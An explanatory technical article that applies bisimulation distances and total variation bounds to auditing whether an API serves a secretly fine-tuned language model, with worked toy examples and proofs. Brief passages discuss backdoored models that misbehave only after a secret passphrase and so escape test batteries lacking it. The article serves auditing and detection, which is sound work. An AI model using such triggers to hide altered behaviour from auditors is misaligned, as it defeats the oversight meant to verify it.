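# Bisimulation distances as bounds on how well black-box tests can tell two AI models apart

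## What does it mean for a test to tell two models apart?

A bisimulation distance is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how differently two probabilistic systems behave, including differences that only emerge many steps later. Researchers in program verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of systems, developed such distances because under exact equivalence, one slightly wrong probability is enough to make two systems count as different. The theory relates the distances to logics and to tests, so it can help describe what an outside observer can learn. Large language models are probabilistic systems too, and outsiders often have to judge them by their outputs alone. A bisimulation distance between a model and an altered copy might therefore limit what testing from the outside can reveal. No published paper seems to have proved such a limit for language models,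 so anyone looking for one has to work from general theorems.

In practice, an auditor might download a language model that a company says it also offers through an API, an interface that takes a prompt and returns text. The auditor suspects that the company has trained the model further and wants to find out. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes this situation, in which the auditor can draw unlimited samples from the local copy and read its probabilities, while the API returns one random completion per call and charges for each. The local copy is the reference model, and a version of it changed by further training is a fine-tuned model.

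There is decent evidence that APIs often serve something other than what customers expect. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) checked 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in summer 2024 and found that 11 gave outputs with a different distribution from Meta's own weights. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) looked at 24 endpoints run by three unofficial resellers, and 11 failed a check against the characteristic outputs of the advertised model. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) flagged 7 of 28. These results don't show that any provider had fine-tuned a model, since compressing the weights, adding a watermark or swapping in a cheaper model could also explain them. *Real Money, Fake Models* also warns that a fingerprint match supports a guess about which model is behind an endpoint but doesn't prove it. Still, *Is Your LLM Relay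 Serving What It Claims?* (2026) lists undisclosed malicious fine-tuning, which can plant harmful or backdoored behaviour, among the more serious risks of buying access through a middleman.

The auditor can run black-box tests. A black-box test is a prompt or conversation sent to a model, together with a rule that scores the output without using the model's internals. A battery is a finite set of such tests, each run a stated number of times. Outputs are random, so one odd answer proves little because the reference model might have produced it too. Any claim to have told two models apart must therefore be about probabilities, and the theory of Markov chains provides the terms for stating it.

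### A language model as a labelled Markov chain

*Linear Distances between Markov Chains* (Daca, Henzinger and colleagues, 2016) studies the auditor's problem in abstract form. It compares a black-box system with a known specification, or with an earlier version of itself, using only runs of the system. The systems are labelled Markov chains. In the current definition, also used in *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2026), such a chain has a finite set of states and a finite set of labels. Each state has one label and one probability distribution over the next state, so the chain moves at random and its next move depends only on its current state. An observer sees only the labels, not the states, and many states may share a label.

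A language model fits this description. It works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) treats every token sequence that fits in the model's context window, the longest stretch of text it can read at once, as a state. The chain moves from "The cat" to "The cat sat" with the probability the model assigns to "sat". Each move adds one token and, once the window is full, drops the oldest. The resulting chain is finite but extremely large. For GPT-3, the paper estimates about 10<sup>9632</sup> non-zero transition probabilities.

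Zekri and colleagues do not label their states, so that step is an addition to their construction. The obvious choice is to label each state with its latest token, since that is what each step adds to the text on the tester's screen. A special end token can lead to a state that the chain never leaves. The prompt then fixes the starting state and the response is the run of labels that follows. One consequence is peculiar to language models. A tester who knows the whole prompt and reads every token can reconstruct the state exactly, which is impossible in most labelled Markov chains. (A hidden system prompt, meaning instructions that the provider places before the user's text, spoils this, because the chain then starts from a longer text than the tester knows about.)

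To compare two models, we treat their chains as a single chain with two disconnected halves. Each prompt corresponds to one starting state in each half, both with the same label, so the difference between the models on that prompt is a difference between two states.

Decoding settings, the rules that turn a network's raw scores into a choice of token, have to count as part of the model. Zhu and colleagues define a model as a distribution over outputs given a prompt and the decoding parameters. One such parameter is temperature, which controls how strongly sampling favours likely tokens. Suppose that at temperature 1, one model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and another gives it 0.9, a gap of 0.3. At temperature zero both always pick their top token, so both always answer "yes" and no test can distinguish them at that step. Conversely, a single set of weights that gives "yes" a probability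 of 0.7 at temperature 1 gives it about 0.84 at temperature 0.5, so an observer would see two different chains.

This complicates audits. *API-TAIL* (2026), a study from TokenRhythm Technologies, notes that honest providers choose temperatures, cut off unlikely tokens, penalise repetition and add default system prompts, usually without documenting any of it. Its researchers had earlier found that one developer's own endpoint applied a repetition penalty of about 1.5. So "the reference model" has to mean particular weights under particular settings, and an auditor who accepts several settings as honest has several reference models.

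### Traces, total variation distance and couplings

A toy example is enough for the remaining definitions. Let the only tokens be "yes" and "no", and let every response be two tokens long. On some prompt, the reference model picks each token with probability 0.5 at both steps. The fine-tuned model does the same, except that after a first "yes" it repeats "yes" with probability 0.9.

A trace is the sequence of labels observed in one run. For a language model, it is the sequence of tokens, and its probability is the product of the next-token probabilities along it.

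| Trace | Reference | Fine-tuned | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes yes | 0.25 | 0.45 | +0.20 |
| yes no | 0.25 | 0.05 | −0.20 |
| no yes | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| no no | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

The total variation distance between two distributions, TV for short, is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to the same event. An event is any set of traces. "At least one yes" has probability 0.75 under both models, so it is useless for telling them apart. "Yes both times" has probability 0.25 under one and 0.45 under the other, a gap of 0.20, and no other event beats that. There is no need to search through all the events to know this. As Chen and Kiefer (2014), in *On the Total Variation Distance of Labelled Markov Chains*, recall, collecting every trace that is at least as likely under one model as under the other always gives an event with the largest gap. Equivalently, with $p(x)$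 and $q(x)$ for the probabilities of trace $x$ under the reference and fine-tuned models,

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \tfrac12 \sum_x |p(x)-q(x)|,$$

which here is half of 0.20 + 0.20. Note that a tester who read only the first token would face a total variation distance of 0. The number of tokens a test observes is its horizon, and lengthening the horizon can raise the distance but never lower it, because every event about the first token is still an event about the longer trace.

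A coupling is a way of running two random systems jointly so that each, seen alone, behaves exactly as before. For example, after a first "yes", the reference model outputs a second "yes" with probability 0.5 and the fine-tuned model does so with probability 0.9. If the models sample independently, their second tokens differ half the time. Suppose instead that they share one number $u$, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and that the reference model outputs "yes" when $u$ is below 0.5 and the fine-tuned model when $u$ is below 0.9. Each model still has the right probabilities, but they now disagree only when $u$ falls between 0.5 and 0.9, which happens with probability 0.4. If the models share a draw in this way for each token, their first tokens always agree. Half the time both first tokens are "yes", and the second tokens then differ with probability 0.4, so the traces differ with probability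 0.20.

That this equals the total variation distance is no accident. Let $X$ be the reference model's trace and $Y$ the fine-tuned model's trace under some coupling, and let $E$ be any event. If $Y$ is in $E$ and $X$ is not, the traces must differ, so

$$\Pr[Y\in E]-\Pr[X\in E] \;\le\; \Pr[Y\in E,\ X\notin E] \;\le\; \Pr[X\neq Y].$$

Every coupling therefore gives an upper bound on the total variation distance, and by a standard result, the bound from the best coupling of the whole traces equals that distance. Bisimulation distances use this idea. The most widely studied of them, the bisimilarity distance, is the smallest probability of ever seeing different labels that is achievable by choosing couplings step by step.

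### The guessing game

Total variation distance (TV) measures how well anyone could tell two models apart from a single trace. Suppose someone secretly tosses a fair coin to choose between the reference model and the fine-tuned model, then shows a guesser one trace from the chosen model. The guesser knows both trace distributions exactly and must name the model. Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, prove that the best possible guesser is right with probability ½ + ½ TV. Chen and Kiefer describe a similar game about anonymity, in which a snoop who knows two users tries to work out which of them left a given trace.

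The proof is short. The best strategy is the likelihood-ratio rule: name the model under which the observed trace is more probable. When trace $x$ appears, this rule collects the larger of $p(x)$ and $q(x)$, each weighted by the coin's ½. Hence

$$\begin{aligned}
\Pr[\text{correct}] &= \sum_x \tfrac12 \max\{p(x),q(x)\}\\
&= \sum_x \tfrac12\left(\frac{p(x)+q(x)}{2}+\frac{|p(x)-q(x)|}{2}\right)\\
&= \tfrac12+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{TV}(p,q).
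\end{aligned}$$

In the toy example, the best strategy is to guess "fine-tuned" after "yes yes" and "reference" after "yes no". The other two traces don't help identify the model. This strategy is right with probability 0.6, compared with 0.5 for guessing at random.

Suppose an auditor raises an alarm whenever the trace falls in some set $E$. The true-positive rate is the probability of an alarm when the model is fine-tuned, $q(E)$, and the false-positive rate is the probability of an alarm on the reference model, $p(E)$. The largest possible value of $q(E)-p(E)$ is, by definition, the total variation distance (TV), and the likelihood-ratio rule achieves it. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) applies the same fact, which statisticians know as Le Cam's lemma, to telling machine text from human text. It states that the true-positive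 rate is at most the false-positive rate plus TV.

With a total variation distance of 0.20, an auditor who tolerates false alarms 5% of the time can catch the fine-tuned model at most 25% of the time. In the toy example, the auditor can catch it only 9% of the time. The most suspicious trace, "yes yes", has probability 0.25 under the reference model, so the auditor can raise the alarm on only one in five of its appearances without exceeding the 5% limit. Achieving the full gap of 0.20 between the detection and false-positive rates requires a false-positive rate of at least 0.25. Total variation distance is the largest such gap over all alarm rules, but the rules that achieve it may raise more false alarms than the auditor tolerates.

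Real auditors are also worse off than the guesser because they must choose a rule without knowing the fine-tuned model's distribution. The ceiling still holds for them, since nobody can do better than a perfectly informed guesser. If an auditor must keep the false-positive rate below 5% for each of several honest settings, each setting has its own ceiling. The fine-tuned model's detectability is limited by the lowest of these, which comes from the honest setting closest to it.

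### From one trace to a battery

A battery's record is everything the tester writes down from all the runs of all its tests. The battery's separation is the total variation distance between the distributions of this record for the reference model and the fine-tuned model. By the argument above, it equals the largest difference between the true-positive and false-positive rates that anyone could achieve from the record. Separation depends on the battery as well as the models. For example, a test that records only whether a toy response contains a "yes" has a separation of 0, while a test that records the full text has a separation of 0.20.

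Can we use the two models' next-token probabilities in each state to compute an upper bound on the separation any battery can achieve? Such a bound would be useful because it would not depend on the results of any battery, which tries only a handful of prompts, and so would also cover the prompts nobody tried.

Chakraborty and colleagues note that if two distributions differ at all, the total variation distance between collections of independent samples from them approaches 1 as the number of samples grows. So if the two models have different output distributions on some prompt, no fixed bound below 1 can limit how well every battery of tests distinguishes them. A usable bound must depend on the size of the battery, and possibly on the horizon as well.

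A successful test also sets a minimum for any such cap. If a battery flags the fine-tuned model 90% of the time and the reference model 5% of the time, its separation is at least 0.85, so any valid cap for that battery must be at least 0.85. But a large cap does not by itself guarantee that a test will succeed. A model fine-tuned to misbehave only after a secret passphrase may be very far from its reference, yet a battery that never includes the passphrase can have a separation of 0.

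## How is a bisimulation distance defined and calculated?

A bisimulation distance is a graded version of probabilistic bisimilarity, an all-or-nothing criterion for when two states of a random system behave identically from then on. Larsen and Skou (1989) introduced this criterion in *Bisimulation Through Probabilistic Testing (Preliminary Report)*. For labelled Markov chains, a bisimulation is a way of sorting the states into classes so that any two states in the same class have the same label and, for every class, the same total probability of moving into that class next. Two states are bisimilar if at least one bisimulation puts them in the same class.

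This looks circular, because checking the probabilities requires already knowing the classes. *Bisimulation for Labelled Markov Processes* (Blute, Desharnais and colleagues, 1997) singles that out as the subtle point. In a finite chain, an easy way round the problem is to sort the states by label alone, then split any class whose members differ in their probabilities of moving to each current class, and repeat until no class needs splitting.

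The transition probabilities of two bisimilar states must have the same total for each class of bisimilar states, but they can differ for individual states within a class. Suppose a coin toss determines the next state, and both heads and tails lead to a triangle that stays on the screen forever. A state with a fair coin and a state with a biased coin are then bisimilar, because each reaches the class of triangle states with probability 1. If tails leads to a square instead, the two states are no longer bisimilar, because they reach the triangle with different probabilities.

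A biased coin is not bisimilar to a fair one, however small the bias is. Van Breugel (2017), in *Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distances*, imagines someone who tosses a coin a million times, sees 485,421 heads and records a probability of 0.48, then improves the estimate to 0.485 after 100 million tosses. These two models of the same coin are not bisimilar to each other, and neither is bisimilar to a fair coin. Further training of a language model shifts almost every next-token probability at least a little, so almost no fine-tuned model is bisimilar to its reference, whether the training changed one answer slightly or all of them completely.

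Calling two states equivalent when their probabilities differ by less than some tolerance does not give a consistent equivalence, because 0.50 may be within the tolerance of 0.55, and 0.55 of 0.60, while 0.50 and 0.60 are too far apart. Desharnais, Gupta and colleagues (1999) recount in *Metrics for Labeled Markov Systems* that this problem led Jou and Smolka to look for a distance. In 1990, they and Giacalone proposed giving each pair of states a number from 0 to 1, with 0 reserved for equivalent states. Such a function is a pseudometric if every state is at distance 0 from itself, the order of the pair doesn't matter, and the distance between two states is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third. Unlike a metric, a pseudometric allows two different states to be at distance 0, as bisimilar states should be.

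### The fixed-point definition

Two states with different labels get distance 1. If their labels agree, we look one step ahead: couple the two next moves, average the distances of the pairs of states they lead to, and choose the coupling that makes this average smallest. Write $\ell(s)$ for the label of state $s$, $\tau(s)$ for its distribution over next states, and $\Omega(s,t)$ for the set of couplings of $\tau(s)$ and $\tau(t)$. Fatmi and colleagues define the bisimilarity distance $\delta$ as the least function that satisfies

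$$\delta(s,t)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \ell(s)\neq\ell(t),\\[4pt] \displaystyle\min_{\omega\in\Omega(s,t)}\sum_{u,v}\omega(u,v)\,\delta(u,v) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The minimum in the second line is the Kantorovich distance, or earth mover's distance, between the two next-state distributions. Here $\omega(u,v)$ is the amount of probability moved from $u$ to $v$, and $\delta(u,v)$ is the distance it moves.

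The coin leads to a triangle or a square. The fair version gives each a probability of 0.5, and the biased version gives the triangle 0.48 and the square 0.52. The optimal plan for turning the first distribution into the second keeps 0.48 on the triangle and 0.50 on the square, and moves the remaining 0.02 from the triangle to the square. Probability that stays in place adds nothing to the total, and the triangle and square are a distance of 1 apart, so the distance between the two versions is 0.02 × 1 = 0.02.

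Van Breugel also gives an example with two tosses. The first toss decides whether the system tosses again or goes to a state that always leads to a triangle. The fair system tosses again with probability 0.5, and its second toss gives a square with probability 0.5. The biased system tosses again with probability 0.48, and its second toss gives a square with probability 0.52. In the plan with the smallest average distance, both systems toss again with probability 0.48, and those states are 0.02 apart. With probability 0.50, both go to the always-triangle state, so the distance is 0. With the remaining probability of 0.02, the fair system tosses again while the biased one goes to the always-triangle state, and these states are 0.5 apart. The distance between the two systems is therefore 0.48 × 0.02 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.0196.

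The fair system ends on a square with probability 0.25, and the biased one with probability 0.48 × 0.52 = 0.2496, so the total variation distance between their traces is only 0.0004, a 49th of the bisimilarity distance. The second bias almost cancels the first in the final outcome, but the bisimilarity distance doesn't reflect this because it uses couplings chosen one step at a time.

The definition also has to specify the least solution because the equation can have more than one. In a chain with a single state, for example, it reduces to $\delta(s,s)=\delta(s,s)$, which every number satisfies. Starting with all distances at 0 and repeatedly applying the right-hand side of the equation produces distances that converge to the least solution, $\delta$. After $n$ rounds, the distances account for every mismatch in the first $n$ labels.

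This also explains why the distance is a probability. If we choose one coupling for every pair of states and run the two systems together under those couplings, there is some probability that they eventually reach a pair of states with different labels. Fatmi and colleagues state that $\delta(s,t)$ is the smallest such probability over all choices of couplings, and Chen, van Breugel and Worrell (2012) give the same characterisation in *On the Complexity of Computing Probabilistic Bisimilarity*. Any choice of couplings therefore gives an upper bound on the distance.

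For a language model, the minimum has an explicit solution, at least if the latest token is the label. Here is a short derivation. Let $D(h)$ be the distance between the two models' states after the same text $h$, and let $p(x\mid h)$ and $q(x\mid h)$ be the probabilities they give to the next token $x$. Pairing two different tokens costs 1, and no pair can cost more, so the best coupling makes the models agree on each token as often as their probabilities permit. That gives

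$$D(h)=1-\sum_x \min\{p(x\mid h),\,q(x\mid h)\}\,\bigl(1-D(hx)\bigr),$$

where $hx$ is the text with $x$ added, and $D$ is 0 once both models have ended their response. In the toy example with "yes" and "no", the overlap after a first "yes" is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, so the distance there is 0.4. After a first "no" it is 0. At the prompt it is therefore 1 − (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.20. This is also the total variation distance, since these two models differ at only one step and there is nothing to cancel.

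The definition reached this form over several years. In 1999 Desharnais and colleagues used a logic whose formulas take values from 0 to 1, and defined the distance between two states as the largest gap in value that any formula can produce. The journal version is *Metrics for labelled Markov processes* (2004). Van Breugel and Worrell brought in the Kantorovich distance in *Towards Quantitative Verification of Probabilistic Transition Systems* (2001). In 2002 Desharnais and her co-authors were the first to define a behavioural distance as a least fixed point. According to van Breugel, he, Hermida, Makkai and Worrell showed in 2005 that the logic and the transport plans give the same distances.

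### An early choice and a late one

The two-toss example had nearly identical traces, but systems can be far apart even when their traces are exactly the same. Bian and Abate give such a pair to illustrate the difference between the behaviour of traces and the behaviour of states. Both systems show the label a twice and then either b or c, with probability 0.5 each.

The late system moves from its start L to a single middle state M, and only then chooses between b and c. The early system chooses when it leaves its start E, going either to the middle state B, which always leads to b, or to the middle state C, which always leads to c. The states L, M, E, B and C all have the label a, so an observer can't see the early choice when it happens.

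Bian and Abate do not calculate the bisimilarity distance for this pair, but it is easy to find by working backwards from the end. In every pair along the way, one of the two systems has only one possible next state. Every possible next state of the other system must be paired with that state, so there is only one coupling.

| Late system | Early system | The only coupling of their next states | Distance |
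|---|---|---|---|
| b | b | both stay at b | 0 |
| c | c | both stay at c | 0 |
| b | c | none needed, as the labels differ | 1 |
| c | b | none needed, as the labels differ | 1 |
| M | B | (b, b) with 0.5, (c, b) with 0.5 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |
| M | C | (b, c) with 0.5, (c, c) with 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 |
| L | E | (M, B) with 0.5, (M, C) with 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5 |

The bisimilarity distance is 0.5, although the total variation distance between the traces is 0. An observer therefore couldn't tell the systems apart from any number of complete runs from the start. Only a tester who could rerun a system from its middle state could distinguish them, because the system that chooses early would then give the same answer every time.

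A coupling of whole traces can avoid the mismatch by using one coin toss at the start to decide both systems' choices. The two traces then always agree, and each system, viewed alone, still has the correct probabilities. But once the early system is in B, the late system must go from M to b with certainty, although its own probability of doing so is 0.5. Step-by-step couplings don't allow this, because they must preserve each system's next-step probabilities given the history of both systems.

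If a language model's prompt and output are both fully visible, an early choice of this kind can't stay hidden, because any choice the model has made is a visible token. The choice could be hidden if a provider withheld some of the tokens. For example, one model might choose "yes" or "no" in hidden reasoning and then write a stock opening sentence before giving the answer, while another might write the same sentence first and choose the answer afterwards.

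### What the variants count as small

The undiscounted distance is small when the two systems can be run together so that they are unlikely ever to show different labels. This can be a harsh standard. Suppose one system always shows the label a, while another starts with a but has a 0.001 probability at each step of switching permanently to b. The second system will eventually switch, so the distance is 1. Several variants of the distance are more lenient, in different ways.

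Discounting gives less weight to differences that appear later. It multiplies the second line of the definition by a factor $c$ between 0 and 1, so a first mismatch after $n$ steps counts for $c^n$ instead of 1. Desharnais and colleagues (1999) give the example of two processes that make a single move, one with probability $p$ and the other with probability $q$. Their distance is $c|p-q|$, and it falls to $c^2|p-q|$ if both processes first take an extra step. Equivalently, if the joint run continues through each step with probability $c$, the discounted distance is the probability that it reaches a mismatch before it stops.

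For the system that switches to b, a discount factor of 0.99 reduces the distance from 1 to about 0.09. The same factor would be a poor choice for comparing long language model answers. If two models write the same 499 tokens of analysis and then give opposite verdicts, the mismatch at token 500 counts for less than 0.007.

Another variant, ε-bisimulation, sets a tolerance for each step. Let $R$ be a symmetric relation between states, and let $R(X)$ be the set of states related to at least one state in $X$. Then $R$ is an ε-bisimulation if related states always have the same label and, for every related pair $(s,t)$ and every set $X$ of states,

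$$\tau(s)(X)\;\le\;\tau(t)(R(X))+\varepsilon.$$

When an ε-bisimulation relates two states, each can match whatever the other may do next with a related move, except for a shortfall in probability of at most ε. The ε-distance between two states is the smallest ε (strictly, the infimum) for which some ε-bisimulation relates them. The relation isn't transitive, but the distances satisfy the triangle inequality. For example, if $s$ and $u$ are within 0.01 of each other and $u$ and $t$ are within 0.02, then $s$ and $t$ are within 0.03.

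Bian and Abate warn against a simpler definition in the literature, which only requires two related states to give the same sets nearly the same probability. This requirement is too weak to limit how differently the states behave over time. For any positive ε, the error bound on the probability of reaching some set of states can rise to 1 in two steps.

Desharnais (2025), in *ε-Distance via Lévy-Prokhorov Lifting*, motivates the ε-distance with the example of a communication channel that loses each message with probability ε. The ε-distance between this channel and a perfect one is ε, which matches the intuition that a slightly faulty implementation is close to its specification. Their undiscounted bisimilarity distance is 1, because the faulty channel will almost surely lose a message eventually. The paper also shows that the ε-distance is a fixed point of the same kind of equation as the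 bisimilarity distance, with the Lévy-Prokhorov distance replacing the Kantorovich distance. The Kantorovich distance averages the distances between all the pairs in a coupling, while the Lévy-Prokhorov distance is the smallest ε for which some coupling keeps all but ε of the probability on pairs at most ε apart.

Neither is always the more lenient, as the examples so far show.

| Systems compared | Undiscounted distance | Discounted, c = 0.99 | ε-distance |
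|---|---|---|---|
| Toy language models ("yes" and "no") | 0.20 | 0.196 | 0.40 |
| Early and late choice | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Switching to b with probability 0.001 per step | 1 | 0.09 | 0.001 |

The ε-distance between the toy models is 0.40 because that is the largest mismatch at any single step, even though the models reach that step only half the time. The ε-distance also does not reflect how small mismatches accumulate. A language model with a 0.001 chance of a visible error at each token has about a 63% chance of at least one error in 1,000 tokens, but its ε-distance from a model that never makes such errors would still be 0.001.

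All these distances compare systems that run by themselves once they have started. A conversation also depends on what the user writes. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a paper that dates from 2004, provide a distance for systems that respond to actions. In a Markov decision process, someone chooses an action $a$ in each state $s$, receives a reward $r_a(s)$ and moves to a random next state with distribution $P_a(s)$. The distance is the least solution of

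$$d(s,t)=\max_a\Bigl(c_R\,\bigl|r_a(s)-r_a(t)\bigr|+c_T\,K_d\bigl(P_a(s),P_a(t)\bigr)\Bigr),$$

where $K_d$ is the Kantorovich distance with $d$ as the freight cost. The weights $c_R$ and $c_T$ are non-negative, add up to at most 1 and set the relative importance of immediate rewards and later behaviour. The paper's purpose was to merge similar states in planning problems, so the rewards were essential.

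A chat model has no rewards, but the rest of the definition still applies if we treat the user's messages as the actions and use labels again for the immediate comparison. (This adaptation is derived here and does not come from Ferns and colleagues.) Between messages, the models generate tokens at random, and the best coupling keeps the two models in agreement for as long as possible. At each user turn, we choose the message that leads to the largest distance. Both conversations contain the same text until the models disagree, so until then this choice can depend on everything written so far, as a real tester's next question can.

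Because of the maximum, the distance is small only if the difference is small for every message anyone could send. Suppose the secret passphrase in the earlier example makes the model do something the reference would never do. On a prompt without the passphrase, the distance is 0 if no messages follow, but if the user's messages are treated as actions and there is no discount, it is 1, however unlikely an ordinary user is to type the passphrase.

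### Algorithms for finite chains

The distance is practical to calculate for a finite chain, even though most pairs of states have infinitely many couplings. Chen and colleagues proved that the calculation takes polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the chain's description. They point out that the total variation distance between traces, by contrast, is NP-hard to compute, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it is unlikely to exist.

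With discounting, the iteration described above calculates the distances by starting with all of them at 0 and applying the definition repeatedly. Each round solves one transport problem per pair of states, for which there are fast standard algorithms. Each round also multiplies the error by at most $c$, so with $c=0.99$ it takes 459 rounds to guarantee an error of at most 0.01. If the chain's probabilities are fractions, the exact distances are fractions with denominators of limited size, so a close enough approximation can be rounded to the exact answer.

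Without discounting, the iteration can be very slow. Chen and colleagues use the switching example, which has three states, with a probability of $2^{-m}$ per step. The true distance is 1, but after $n$ rounds the iteration has reached at most $n\cdot 2^{-m}$. With $m=30$, it needs more than 500 million rounds to reach 0.5.

They first find the bisimilar pairs and set the distance between the states in each pair to 0. The equation then has only one solution, which is also the largest set of numbers that satisfies a list of linear inequalities. This makes the problem a linear program, meaning that a linear expression is maximized under linear constraints. The list can be extremely long, since it has an inequality for every corner of every set of couplings. But the ellipsoid method, a classical algorithm for linear programs, doesn't need the whole list. It only needs a quick way to find an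 inequality that a proposed answer violates, which can be done by solving one transport problem per pair of states.

The ellipsoid method is slow in practice, so *On-the-Fly Computation of Bisimilarity Distances* (2017) reformulates the problem as a linear program of polynomial size, which faster general-purpose solvers can handle. Bian and Abate cite an algorithm that finds the largest ε-bisimulation on $n$ states in time at most proportional to $n^7$.

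Actions make the calculation slower. For the distance of Ferns and colleagues, the work is proportional to the number of actions, which for a chat model is the number of possible messages. In probabilistic automata, a state may have several possible next-step distributions, with no probabilities for choosing between them. *Computing Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distances for Probabilistic Automata* (2019) treats the undiscounted distance for these automata as the value of a game and improves the players' strategies step by step. The method can take exponential time in the worst case, but in experiments it ran orders of magnitude faster than earlier methods.

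"Polynomial" always refers to the size of the chain. For a chain as large as GPT-3's, even reading the input is impossible.

### One transport problem between whole processes

The calculations so far solve a separate small transport problem at each pair of states. Calo, Jonsson and colleagues (2024), in *Bisimulation Metrics are Optimal Transport Distances, and Can be Computed Efficiently*, showed that discounted bisimulation distances also solve one large transport problem between whole processes. This problem pairs infinite runs of one process with infinite runs of the other. Two paired runs differ by the discounted sum of their differences at each step, and the distance between the processes is the smallest average difference over all bicausal couplings. In a bicausal coupling, what each process does next may be correlated with what the other does at the same moment but can't depend on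 the other's future.

Probability theorists had studied these transport distances separately, and Calo and colleagues believe nobody had pointed out the connection before. They used it to develop a faster algorithm, which adapts a popular method for approximate transport problems to Markov chains. Their distance differs slightly from the discounted one defined above. It uses numerical labels and adds up the differences at every step, while the earlier definition counts only the first mismatch between labels.

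The undiscounted bisimilarity distance can also be described using couplings. By a result that Fatmi and colleagues state, it is the lowest probability that the labels of a pair of runs ever differ, over all couplings that don't look ahead. If we allow couplings that do look ahead, the lowest probability is the total variation distance between the traces. In the example of the early and late choice, allowing couplings to look ahead reduces the probability from 0.5 to 0.

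## Which tests does the distance speak for?

A tester measures properties of a system, such as the probability that its second token is "yes". Couplings define the bisimilarity distance, but it also equals the largest difference between two states in any property that a certain logic can express. The distance therefore limits the measurements that this logic can express. These don't include one important kind of test, in which the tester restarts a system several times from the same point.

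### A logic whose formulas have values

In quantitative probabilistic modal logic, a formula has a value from 0 to 1 in each state, rather than being either true or false as in ordinary logic. The version below follows *A van Benthem Theorem for Quantitative Probabilistic Modal Logic* (Wild, Schröder and colleagues, 2018), with the labels of a Markov chain as the basic properties.

| Formula | Value in state $s$ |
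|---|---|
| a label $a$ | 1 if $s$ has the label $a$, otherwise 0 |
| a constant $q$ | $q$ |
| $\neg\varphi$ | $1-\varphi(s)$ |
| $\min(\varphi,\psi)$ | the smaller of $\varphi(s)$ and $\psi(s)$ |
| $\varphi\ominus q$ | $\varphi(s)-q$, or 0 if that is negative |
| $\text{next}\,\varphi$ | $\sum_u \tau(s)(u)\,\varphi(u)$, the expected value of $\varphi$ after one step |

Negation and minimum together also give the maximum of two formulas.

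In the toy example of the two "yes" and "no" models, the formula next(min(yes, next yes)) is the probability that both tokens are "yes". This is because the inner minimum is 0 if the first token is "no", and is the probability of a second "yes" if the first token is "yes". At the prompt, the formula's value is 0.25 for the reference model and 0.45 for the fine-tuned model. The difference of 0.20 equals their bisimilarity distance.

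The general theorem is that for any two states $s$ and $t$ of a finite labelled Markov chain,

$$\delta(s,t)=\sup_{\varphi}\,|\varphi(s)-\varphi(t)|,$$

where $\varphi$ ranges over all formulas. The supremum is the smallest number that no gap exceeds, and sometimes no single formula reaches it. Take the system that switches permanently from a to b with probability 0.001 per step, and compare it with one that always shows a. Their distance is 1. Each formula looks only a fixed number of steps ahead, and the probability of seeing b within 5,000 steps is about 0.993. Looking further ahead brings the gap closer to 1, but it never gets there.

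*Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains* (2025) gives the theorem for the quantitative mu-calculus, a larger logic with operators for unlimited repetition. These operators let a single formula express the probability of eventually seeing b. The supremum is the same for this larger logic, so the distance also bounds differences in properties with no time limit.

Fatmi and colleagues use this to save work in program verification. In their example, two states are 0.05 apart, and an engineer wants to know the probability of eventually reaching a state labelled orange from each. If an error of 0.1 is acceptable, the engineer can calculate the probability for one state and use it for the other. The same goes for every other formula, since no formula's probability can differ between the two states by more than 0.05.

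For a language model, the cap covers any yes-or-no rule about the first $n$ tokens of a response, including rules nobody has thought of yet. We can write such a rule as a formula with one branch per possible token, where each branch is a condition on the rest of the response. Suppose the reference model breaks a rule on some prompt with probability 0.02, and the fine-tuned model is 0.05 away from it on that prompt. Then the fine-tuned model breaks the rule with probability at most 0.07.

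### No operator enlarges a difference

The easy half of the theorem is that $|\varphi(s)-\varphi(t)|\le\delta(s,t)$ for every formula and every pair of states. If the labels of $s$ and $t$ differ, the distance is 1 and the inequality holds automatically. If they agree, we build the formula up one operator at a time and check that each step preserves the inequality.

Constants and labels have the same value in both states. Negation turns the values $x$ and $y$ into $1-x$ and $1-y$, which are as far apart as $x$ and $y$. Subtracting a constant lowers both values equally, and replacing negative results with 0 never moves them farther apart.

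For the minimum, suppose that $\min(\varphi,\psi)$ is smaller in $s$ than in $t$, and let $\chi$ be whichever of the two formulas is smaller in $s$. The minimum equals $\chi(s)$ in $s$ and is at most $\chi(t)$ in $t$, so it differs between $s$ and $t$ by no more than $\chi$ does. We already know that $\chi$ satisfies the inequality, so the minimum does too.

The remaining operator is "next", which is where couplings come in. Let $\omega$ be the best coupling of the next moves from $s$ and $t$. Since $\omega$ gives each system its own correct probabilities,

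$$\begin{aligned}
|(\text{next}\,\varphi)(s)-(\text{next}\,\varphi)(t)|
&=\Bigl|\sum_{u,v}\omega(u,v)\,\bigl(\varphi(u)-\varphi(v)\bigr)\Bigr|\\
&\le\sum_{u,v}\omega(u,v)\,\delta(u,v)=\delta(s,t).
\end{aligned}$$

The inequality in the middle uses what we already know about $\varphi$, and the last step is the definition of the distance.

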